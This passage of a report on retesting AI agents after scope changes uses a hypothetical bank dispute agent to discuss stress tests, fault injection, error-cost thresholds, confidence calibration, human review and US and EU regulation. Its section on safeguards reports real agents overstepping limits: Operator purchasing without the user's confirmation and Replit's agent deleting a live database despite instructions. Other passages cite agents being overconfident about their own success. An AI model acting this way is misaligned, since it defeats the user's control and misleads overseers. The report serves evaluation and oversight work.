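Both columns use the larger limit, so the differences show the effect of adding the playbook there. They do not compare the smaller limit with the larger one. At the smaller limit, the same playbook raised Qwen3-32B's search calls by only 15% and its tool calls by 12%, and overlong runs fell from 3% to 1%. (A second breakdown in the paper puts the rise in overlong runs at the larger limit at 12% to 26%.)

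When asked about the age gap between Olympic sisters, the agent with the playbook made three tool calls under the smaller limit. Under the larger limit it made 100 without stopping, most of them near-identical searches. Average accuracy rose only from 45.3% to 46.7%. A bank that checked only the success rate would miss that each case now took more than twice as many tool calls.

New instructions did not fix the problem. A playbook derived from Qwen3-32B's own failed runs raised tool calls to 36.1 per run, and accuracy was 46.0%.

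Lin and colleagues call this part of their work an exploratory stress test and warn against reading it as a general law about long contexts. The test centres on one playbook and 100 public problems, and it doesn't identify the cause inside the model. The result gives a bank reason to retest old instructions after raising the limit, but it doesn't predict what will happen.

Their other experiments show that a playbook's effect depends on details a bank might not think to record. In a simulated household, playbooks mostly helped when the model always chose its most likely next word. A small increase in randomness turned one playbook's 6.9-point gain for a small model into a 16.0-point loss, though larger models kept their gains. On τ²-bench, only one gain among 135 combinations of playbook, model and business remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.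 In one airline task, a playbook from the telephone company led the agent to send an unnecessary compensation certificate, and success fell from 62% to 12%. The researchers chose that task as an illustration, and it isn't typical.

They recommend fixing the test cases and decision criteria in advance, comparing cost and stopping behaviour as well as accuracy, and keeping the option of returning to the previous version. Their own cost alarm, set to go off at five extra tool calls per run, shows why the criteria need care. A small trial with another model found an increase of 0.26 calls per run, and the main test found 4.86. Neither set off the alarm, although the second was an increase of 347%. The bank should probably set a relative limit as well as an absolute one, and it shouldn't rely on a handful of trial runs.

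### Busy days and failing tools

High demand can change an agent's results without making any single case harder. To test this, the bank turns the disputes from its busiest days into scenarios for simulated customers and starts them at their original times on a test system. It then runs the same scenarios spaced further apart. If the agent succeeds less often on the busy run than on the slower one, the load is the likely cause.

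The test should include the staff who receive handovers. Suppose the agent normally gets 40 disputes an hour and hands over 10% of them. Staff can settle 12 an hour, so they can easily handle these four. On the busiest day, the agent gets 180 disputes an hour and hands over 18, so the queue grows by six an hour. After four hours, 24 customers are waiting and the next one will wait two hours. If slow tools cause the agent to hand over 20% instead, the queue grows by 24 an hour. The test should also include the supplier's usage limits, since a quota stopped most of the attempts in the web-shop audit described earlier.

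The bank should then slow or remove one tool at a time and watch what the agent does.

| Fault | What the agent should do | Failure to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The account lookup takes a minute | Tell the customer there is a delay | Guessing the transaction details |
| The dispute tool opens a dispute but returns a time-out error | Check whether the dispute exists before trying again | Opening a second dispute |
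| The lookup returns yesterday's records | Notice the date and say that recent charges may be missing | Telling the customer that no such charge exists |
| The credit tool is unavailable | Record the request and hand it over | Saying that it has paid the credit |

The time-out is probably the most dangerous fault, because the agent usually retries after an error, and that could pay a customer twice. After testing single faults, the bank should test combinations, since heavy load tends to slow several tools together. It can increase each delay from two seconds to five, 20 and 60 to find where the agent stops meeting the acceptance criteria.

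The bank needs to test noise and long sessions the same way. It can run one dispute with a clear scan of a receipt and again with a blurred one. It can also place the same dispute after five messages and again after 50, with the customer correcting the amount near the start of each session, and check whether the agent still uses the corrected amount.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Failures that cluster at certain times or places do not prove that the time or place caused them. In autumn 2025, people in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo's driverless cars were passing school buses that had stopped for children. These reports do not by themselves show that the cars had trouble with new cities or with school-run traffic. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025),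 which describes an incident in Atlanta, the cars had driven so many miles that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blames a software change. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo recalled all 3,067 vehicles with the affected software, wherever they operated. This is Waymo's own account, but it is specific and fits the timing of the reports.

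The record does not support a link between the incidents and new cities. Bus-mounted cameras recorded the Austin incidents (Education Week, 2026), so a city without such cameras could have had just as many and reported none. A fair comparison would also have to account for how often the cars met stopped buses in each city.

School buses pick up and drop off children around school hours, so a fault in handling stopped buses will appear then, whatever its cause. There is no evidence that the cars handled stopped buses better at other hours. A test on driving from the summer holidays would include few school buses and could easily miss the fault, though Waymo's recall report doesn't show whether this happened with the August release. An opening notice from NHTSA (2026) describes a separate investigation into a collision near a Santa Monica school at drop-off time in January 2026. A child ran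 into the road from behind a double-parked car, which is a different problem from handling stopped buses.

The repair did not end the incidents. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about a software update. Some of those five may have involved cars without the update, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November. The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours. Waymo declined because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

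At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus one morning in January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A bank whose agent consults staff therefore has to test the staff's answers too, including at busy times.

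In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

### Setting an expiry date

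The bank should give its evidence an expiry date and list conditions that would make it expire sooner. There is no standard interval. The money-laundering example in the earlier section used one month, but a bank that learns a dispute's outcome only after six weeks could not complete a new test every month. A more practical date is the start of the next season the tests did not cover. If the bank tested only disputes from March to May, the evidence might expire on 31 October.

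The conditions come from the edges of what the bank tested. For the hypothetical agent, they might be:

- more than 180 disputes in an hour, the busiest hour in the replay
- a share of disputes about undelivered goods above the highest share in the tests
- account lookups slower than the longest delay at which the agent still met the acceptance criteria
- any change to the model, its context limit or its randomness setting

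The bank can have software check all of these as part of its monitoring. It should also decide in advance what happens when one of them occurs. Instead of switching the agent off, it may be able to narrow the agent's scope to conditions that the evidence still covers. Waymo did this after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to a recall notice (NHTSA, 2026), the company tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent repair.

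Narrowing the agent's scope gives the bank's staff more work, possibly on the day they can least handle it. If the evidence only covers volumes up to 180 disputes an hour, and above that every new dispute goes to staff who can together settle 12 an hour, the queue will grow by at least 168 an hour. It would be better for the agent to keep recording complaints and collecting documents while staff make the decisions over the following days. The bank has to test that reduced role beforehand too, including whether the agent correctly tells customers when to expect an answer.

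## Moving the agent to decisions with higher stakes

Suppose the hypothetical bank keeps its customers, policy and working conditions the same but lets the agent decide disputes worth $20,000. Until now, a serious error has meant paying about $200 to someone who had no right to it and who then withdrew the money. The agent's success rate could stay at 93.4% while each serious error costs about 100 times as much.

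Stakes can rise even if the sums stay the same. A credit sent by instant transfer is harder to get back than one posted to a card account. If an agent moves from writing individual refusal letters to editing their template, one mistake can mislead thousands of customers instead of one.

### Expected loss

Expected loss combines how often errors happen with how much they cost. The bank multiplies the probability of each type of error by its cost and adds the results:

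expected loss per case = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

None of the agent's 66 failures in the consumer test was a serious error, but its rate of serious errors may still be above zero. An agent that makes one in every 2,000 cases will usually get through 1,000 without any. The bank can calculate the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is ε, the chance of n independent cases without a serious error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.3% for 1,000 cases. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, applies this exact formula to its own error-free results.

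Suppose also that staff spend $5 correcting each ordinary failure.

| Type of error | Rate | Loss per case if a serious error costs $200 | Loss per case if it costs $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary failure | 6.6% | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Serious error | At most 0.3% | At most $0.60 | At most $60 |

The $60 is an upper bound, and the true figure could be close to zero. But at the higher stakes, almost all the possible loss comes from an error that the bank has never observed.

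The bound also depends on how many independent cases the test contained. *SpecLook* warns that several questions about one image are not independent, and *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated attempts at one task. If the bank's 1,000 disputes were 250 groups of four near-identical complaints, the bank should count them as 250 cases. The bound would then be 1.2%, or about $240 per case at the higher stakes.

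The bound also depends on which cases could have produced the error. If only complex disputes can lead to a serious error, the consumer test contained just 50 relevant cases, and the upper bound on their error rate is 5.8%. Complex disputes make up 30% of the small-business mix, so up to 1.7% of all small-business disputes could end in a serious error. At $20,000 per error, that is up to about $350 per dispute.

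### What the formula leaves out

Expected loss treats a large, rare harm as equal to many small ones that add up to the same sum. A bank can absorb many small losses, but a shop that goes bankrupt after a wrong decision is not helped by the bank's low average loss. Some harms also have no natural price. A customer with a legal right to dispute a charge keeps that right even if refusing the dispute would save money overall. Official risk tiers partly reflect this, since they depend more on the kind of decision than on a calculated loss.

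A company that counts only its own costs can also overlook harm to its customers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices a content-moderation review at the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay, and an undetected error at the business the company expects to lose when customers leave. A bank that used this method would assign almost no cost to wrongly refusing a customer who stays.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for whether errors happen one at a time or many at once. Suppose two agents each handle 500 disputes a day, and each serious error loses $20,000. The first makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases, at random. The second makes none on 999 days out of 1,000, then gets every case wrong on the remaining day after a faulty update. Both have an expected loss of $20 per case, but the second can lose $10 million in a day, and a test on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal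 the problem.

### When to hand a case over

Suppose a staff review costs $6 and always reaches the right decision. If the agent acts, the bank's expected loss is the probability of a serious error times its cost. If the agent hands the case over, the bank pays for the review. The agent should therefore act only if

probability of a serious error × cost of the error < cost of review

If an error costs $200, the probability of an error has to be below 6/200, or 3%. If it costs $20,000, the probability has to be below 6/20,000, or 0.03%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate, and that consistent over- or underconfidence raises the cost.

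The bank's 0.3% bound is well below the first limit, so the old test supports letting the agent act on similar $200 disputes. But the bound is ten times the second limit, so the test can't establish whether the agent is good enough for $20,000 decisions. An agent with a serious-error rate of 0.1%, more than three times the second limit, would still have a 37% chance of handling 1,000 cases without a serious error.

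Letting the agent act only when it is very confident doesn't solve this. Suppose it reported at least 99.97% confidence on 600 of the old disputes and made no serious errors on them. The upper bound would then be 0.5%, which is 17 times the limit. The bound is higher than before because there are fewer cases. Since the test contained no serious errors, the bank also has no evidence that the agent would be less confident when it was about to make one.

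Telling the agent how serious an error would be can improve its decisions about when to act, but it isn't always enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple rule for that case. The models then chose whether to act or hand the case over. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the rule was about 53% accurate, while two other models tended to hand over most cases however accurate the rule was. When the researchers said that an error was four times as bad as a handover, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved without extended reasoning.

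The bank's ratio at the higher stakes is more than 3,000 to one, far outside the range of that test. Other results are mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when they were too uncertain to justify answering. According to the overview in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), some models decline more often as the confidence threshold rises, but not at the right point. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The bank should calculate the threshold itself and have software outside the agent enforce it.

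### What average success hides

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same cases each time or whether anyone could predict the failures. Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties separately, using twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files.

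| Property | What the researchers did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and resource use | Results varied between runs for all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with tool faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Asked for the agent's confidence after each task | Agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench |
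| Safety | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over the period, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

The consistency measure for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs. An agent that always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. An agent that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36, although both succeed 80% of the time. A bank can find the cases the first agent fails and send them to staff, which it can't do with the second agent because any case might fail.

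Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that. Their reply is stronger under the bank's limit of 0.03%, because an agent that made serious errors in only 1% of cases would make them at about 33 times that rate.

The safety results are useful for comparing models, but they can't justify a $20,000 limit. The scale gives the worst violation four times the weight of the mildest, whereas the bank's costs differ by a factor of 4,000. The results also cover only 26 airline tasks, which makes 130 runs at five per task. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be 2.3% if the runs were independent, and it is higher because repeated runs of the same task are not.

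### How well confidence predicts failure

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that the agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which cases to hand over. If the bank's agent reported 93.4% confidence on every consumer dispute, it would be calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't help the bank find the 66 failures. The bank also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures.

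Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this gap in a small question-answering model. The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated of the scores they compared, but it separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. It also took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, too few for a bank to set a precise threshold. A classifier trained on the model's internal state separated them much better. It accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

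The evidence from agents is also discouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was right. In the last two columns below, 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure | Same, after a prompt to look for bugs |
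| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% | 64% |

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but the gains in telling successes from failures were not statistically significant. The tasks were hard, which leaves more room for overconfidence than easy tasks would. On τ-bench, whose customer-service tasks are closer to the bank's, Rabanser and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident cases worked no better than setting aside random ones, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it worked modestly better. Newer models still have this problem. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100.

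Training can make an agent's confidence a better guide to whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict whether a whole task would succeed. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the agent was more confident at a step from a successful run than at one from a failed run about 50% of the time before training and 68% to 85% of the time after. The trained agent was better at predicting which tasks it would fail than which attempts at the same task would fail. In two of the three environments, a simple prediction based on the number of steps and the length of the output did as well or better.

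Past cases may be a better guide than the agent's own impression. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from records of earlier tasks. On one set of software tasks where failed runs showed no obvious errors, this raised the same kind of score from 72% to 86%, averaged over four models. The bank has thousands of old files it could use this way, though few may involve $20,000. A better confidence score would help the bank choose which cases staff should see first, but it would not establish an error rate of 0.03%.

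### How well people catch an agent's errors

The handover rule was based on the assumption that reviewers are always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) removes that assumption by including the reviewer's chance of success in the threshold. If the bank's reviewers make a serious error in one case out of 1,000, the agent should hand over a $20,000 case when its confidence is below 99.87%, instead of 99.97%. The expected loss from reviewer errors is $20 per case, more than three times the cost of the review, so the quality of the review can matter more than its price when the stakes are high.

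People miss errors made by the agents they supervise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result, even though a person was supervising. In a later study, also with 12 people, a new display helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. Both studies are small, but the last result is a concern for any bank that judges its review screen by how much staff like it.

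Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing an agent's work makes people worse at reviewing it. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely, and those who no longer do the task lose the skill to judge it. The problem is worse when serious errors are rare. If one proposal in 1,000 contains a serious error and a reviewer handles 40 a day, the reviewer meets one about every 25 working days, and approving quickly will seem safe for most of that time.

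The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected errors less often when a correction took extra work. If the bank's staff can approve a credit with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, the bank is encouraging approval.

Experienced dispute staff may do better than these experiments suggest, especially if they are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, and overreliance was weaker in the other studies that did the same. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that many controlled studies use artificial checking tasks.

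The bank can measure this by planting known errors among real proposals, as described earlier for careless approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what people find when they have enough time. A short trial is weak evidence, because even if staff catch all 20 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as 14% under the formula for zero observed failures.

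Adding AI reviewers may help less than expected, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

### Choosing a safeguard

Narrower permissions are the strongest safeguard when the bank can identify the dangerous action. An agent that has no tool for releasing money can't release it, however confident it is. The software has to enforce the limit, because agents don't always follow instructions. Rabanser and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation and Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent can also do harm through the information it gives. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered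 the airline to pay damages. Similarly, the bank's staff may release a wrong credit because the agent prepared a convincing file.

A limit on the value of each decision lets the agent keep handling smaller ones without review. If a review costs $6 and the error rate is at most 0.3%, the bank breaks even at $2,000, so the consumer test can support unreviewed decisions up to about that size if the rate carries over. This limit doesn't stop the agent from paying ten $2,000 credits to the same customer, so the bank also needs a daily limit per customer and another across all customers. The overall limit also reduces the losses from a faulty update. Neither daily limit prevents harm that has no fixed price, such as revealing account details to a former employee.

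An error costs less if the action can be reversed. For example, the bank could hold a credit for five days before the customer can withdraw it. If staff caught 95% of wrong credits in that time, the average cost of a $20,000 error would fall to $1,000 and the handover limit would rise to 0.6%. But someone has to notice the error, and a hold can harm a business that needs the money to pay wages. A reversal also involves more than correcting the balance. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, includes checks on whether the agent told the customer what went wrong and got agreement before making the correction. A bank should test the reversal process before relying on it.

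Human approval is most useful for unusual cases that fixed limits don't cover. It fails when staff approve by habit, when cases arrive faster than they can review them, or when they see only the agent's summary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and reserving human review for novel, irreversible or high-impact ones. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a case is worth reviewing only if the reviewer can change the outcome. A person who can't check whether a receipt is genuine adds little by approving the credit. For the largest disputes, the bank could have staff record their own decision before they see the agent's, which costs more than $6 but makes the check more independent.

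The bank shouldn't deploy the agent if one error could do harm that the bank can't limit, reverse or reliably catch. Leaving the decisions to staff avoids the agent's errors, but staff make errors too, and a business can lose its claim if they decide slowly. Before ruling the agent out, the bank should have experienced staff recheck a random sample of the $20,000 disputes that people have already decided. If staff made serious errors in 0.5% of them, requiring a rate of 0.03% from the agent could keep a worse process in place. The bank would still need evidence that the agent is better, and it could start gathering that evidence by having the agent check the staff's decisions without any power to change them.

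## When laws and supervisors call for a new assessment

A company that moves its agent to new customers, or gives it more authority, may have to reassess the agent even if the company is satisfied with the old evidence. The European Union's AI Act and US medical-device law can require a new assessment when a product or its purpose changes. US bank supervisors have only described good practice for AI agents and left the decision to the company.

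Suppose the hypothetical bank had instead started by using its agent only to draft replies to consumers, while an employee decided every dispute. It now wants the agent to decide small businesses' disputes by itself. This would change both the customers and the agent's authority, and regulators treat the two changes differently.

### US guidance on models

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on this question for 15 years. It covered the risk of making decisions with faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. It asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

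The Federal Reserve's new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, sets no interval for validation. The agencies expect the timing to depend on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and what data the bank has. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, they advise it to consider further analysis of the new use and to review its existing controls. They also advise monitoring that accounts for changes in products, clients and market conditions. They warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

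This advice fits the bank's move well, but it doesn't apply to the agent. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but another footnote still allows them to act against a violation of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

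Some of the agent's tools may still fall under the guidance, such as a conventional statistical model that estimates how likely a charge is to be fraudulent. If the bank built the model from consumer accounts, using it for businesses extends it beyond its original use. The bank would then have official advice about the model but none about the agent that acts on its estimates.

Smaller banks have even more freedom. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025), the OCC had already promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how widely it validates its models.

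In the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a legal summary from November, describes the regulatory background without mentioning such a request, but this is only weak evidence that the agencies had not issued one.

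By October, supervisors were asking banks directly about the limits on agents, the records of their decisions and the means of shutting them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a report with Reuters' sourcing. The unnamed sources said that supervisors were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

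### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in normal business. The bulletin's title, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the federal government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out.

The OCC groups its considerations under six pillars. The descriptions below follow Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the last column applies them to the hypothetical bank.

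| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the bank's move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The actions that the agent may take | May it refuse a dispute, or only open one? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | What does a wrong refusal cost a small business? |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | What stops the agent from issuing too large a credit? |
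| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Who answers for decisions that no employee made? |
| Resilience | Containing and repairing failures while essential work continues | Could staff take over all the disputes tomorrow? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Which tests used disputes from businesses? |

The pillars contain 16 components, such as privacy, performance monitoring and testing. Two of them deal directly with a move. Under the first, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must step in, both before deployment and after a material change. The scope table described earlier holds much the same information. Under the second, the bank may reassess the risk of each use at the same points.

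Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, without prescribing steps. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may refer to it during an examination. A bank that let its agent start deciding cases without a new assessment would not break a rule in the framework, but it might struggle to answer an examiner's questions.

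The OCC also asks examiners to consider scope drift, the spread of an agent's use beyond its approved purpose, according to a summary in the National Law Review. At the bank, this could start with employees sending the agent's drafts unread on busy days, although nobody had approved letting the agent decide. A duty to reassess that applies only when someone submits a change request would not cover this.

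Steptoe explains that validating an agent at a single point in time may not be enough when its outputs vary from run to run, or when updates, prompts or suppliers change its behaviour. A bank can reassess the agent after each supplier update only if it knows the update happened. The supplier may have built the agent on another company's model, and the bank may have no contract with that company. The bank is still accountable for the results, so it needs a contract that obliges its supplier to report changes to the underlying model as well as changes it makes itself.

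### How the tiers treat authority and customers

The framework sorts AI uses into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can explain the output, and where the system comes from. Tier 4 is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for critical uses, in which a largely autonomous system could affect customers or the bank's finances.

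The drafting agent already handles account data, so it probably belongs above the lowest tier. Letting it decide disputes would move it higher. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives some of the OCC's examples, which place agent-initiated messages to customers in Tier 2 and real-time credit decisions in Tier 1. An agent that refuses claims and issues credits seems to belong in at least Tier 2, and perhaps in Tier 1 if the sums are large or hard to recover. The OCC gives no scoring formula or fixed list of controls for each tier, so two examiners could reasonably disagree.

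An agent's tier depends on more than its technical sophistication. The OCC considers that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A change in an agent's permissions can therefore call for a new assessment even if its model, instructions and test scores stay the same.

The tiers are less sensitive to a change of customers. Suppose the bank kept the agent on drafting and added small businesses. The agent's autonomy, data and supplier would be the same, and employees could still correct its drafts, so the tier would probably stay the same. But these customers' harder mix of cases could make the drafts worse, and a bank that reassessed its agent only when the tier changed would miss this. The tier helps the bank decide how strong the controls should be, but the bank still needs the scope table to find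 what its tests didn't cover.

None of this changes the bank's existing duties to its customers. Under Regulation Z, a card issuer generally has to resolve a consumer's billing error within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most, whether an employee or an AI agent decides the dispute. The rule is enforceable, but it covers the customer's claim and does not require any particular test of the agent. Business customers generally don't have this protection.

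### When the EU AI Act requires a new assessment

The EU AI Act requires reassessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers (the companies that develop them or market them under their own names) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include deciding card disputes. The nearest entry covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, not disputed charges. The hypothetical bank could therefore let its agent decide small businesses' disputes without triggering a conformity assessment, even if each dispute were worth $20,000.

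Suppose a bank buys an agent that drafts letters to loan applicants, then lets it decide loan applications from individuals. The agent now evaluates their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The bank counts as the provider under Article 25 because it changed the agent's intended purpose in a way that made the agent high-risk. It takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original supplier has to cooperate, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the applicants were limited companies instead, the Act's high-risk entry for creditworthiness would not apply, because it covers only natural persons.

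Article 43(4) requires a system that has already passed its assessment to be assessed again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. A change planned in the original assessment therefore does not require a new one.

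Whether an extension requires a new assessment depends largely on how the provider described the agent's purpose. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use in the provider's documents. If the loan agent's documents mentioned only salaried applicants, extending it to self-employed people would change the intended purpose. If the documents said "individual applicants" from the start, the purpose would be unchanged, and the bank would need a new assessment only if the extension affected compliance. It might, for example, if accuracy for self-employed people fell below the level the provider had declared.

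This gives providers a reason to describe a system's purpose broadly. A broad description should also require broader evidence at the first assessment, but that protection depends on how carefully someone checks the evidence. For creditworthiness systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the duty to reassess, though binding, does not guarantee an independent opinion before the change.

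The loan agent's applicants can change even if the bank alters nothing, for example when more people with irregular incomes apply. This is not a modification of the system, so it does not by itself trigger a new conformity assessment. Article 72 partly covers this gap by requiring providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. If the data show that the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct, withdraw or disable it.

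A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Most systems in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that had used an agent for loan decisions since 2026 might therefore extend it to new applicants without a conformity assessment, as long as it did not redesign the agent. This exception would be large, because moving an agent to new customers often requires no redesign.

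EU data-protection law may apply sooner. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment for some risky uses of personal data and, where necessary, a review of that assessment when the risk changes. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the hypothetical bank served sole traders in the EU, replacing the employee's decision with the agent's could trigger both rules. The review would focus on people's rights and data, so the bank couldn't treat it as evidence that the agent decides disputes correctly.

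### Approving changes in advance

A duty to reassess every significant change is hard to meet when software changes often. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. US medical-device law has a more developed version of this idea.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before their makers can sell them. For most of these, the maker needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again each time.

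In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts in these plans for AI software. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, any retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the steps for releasing an update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

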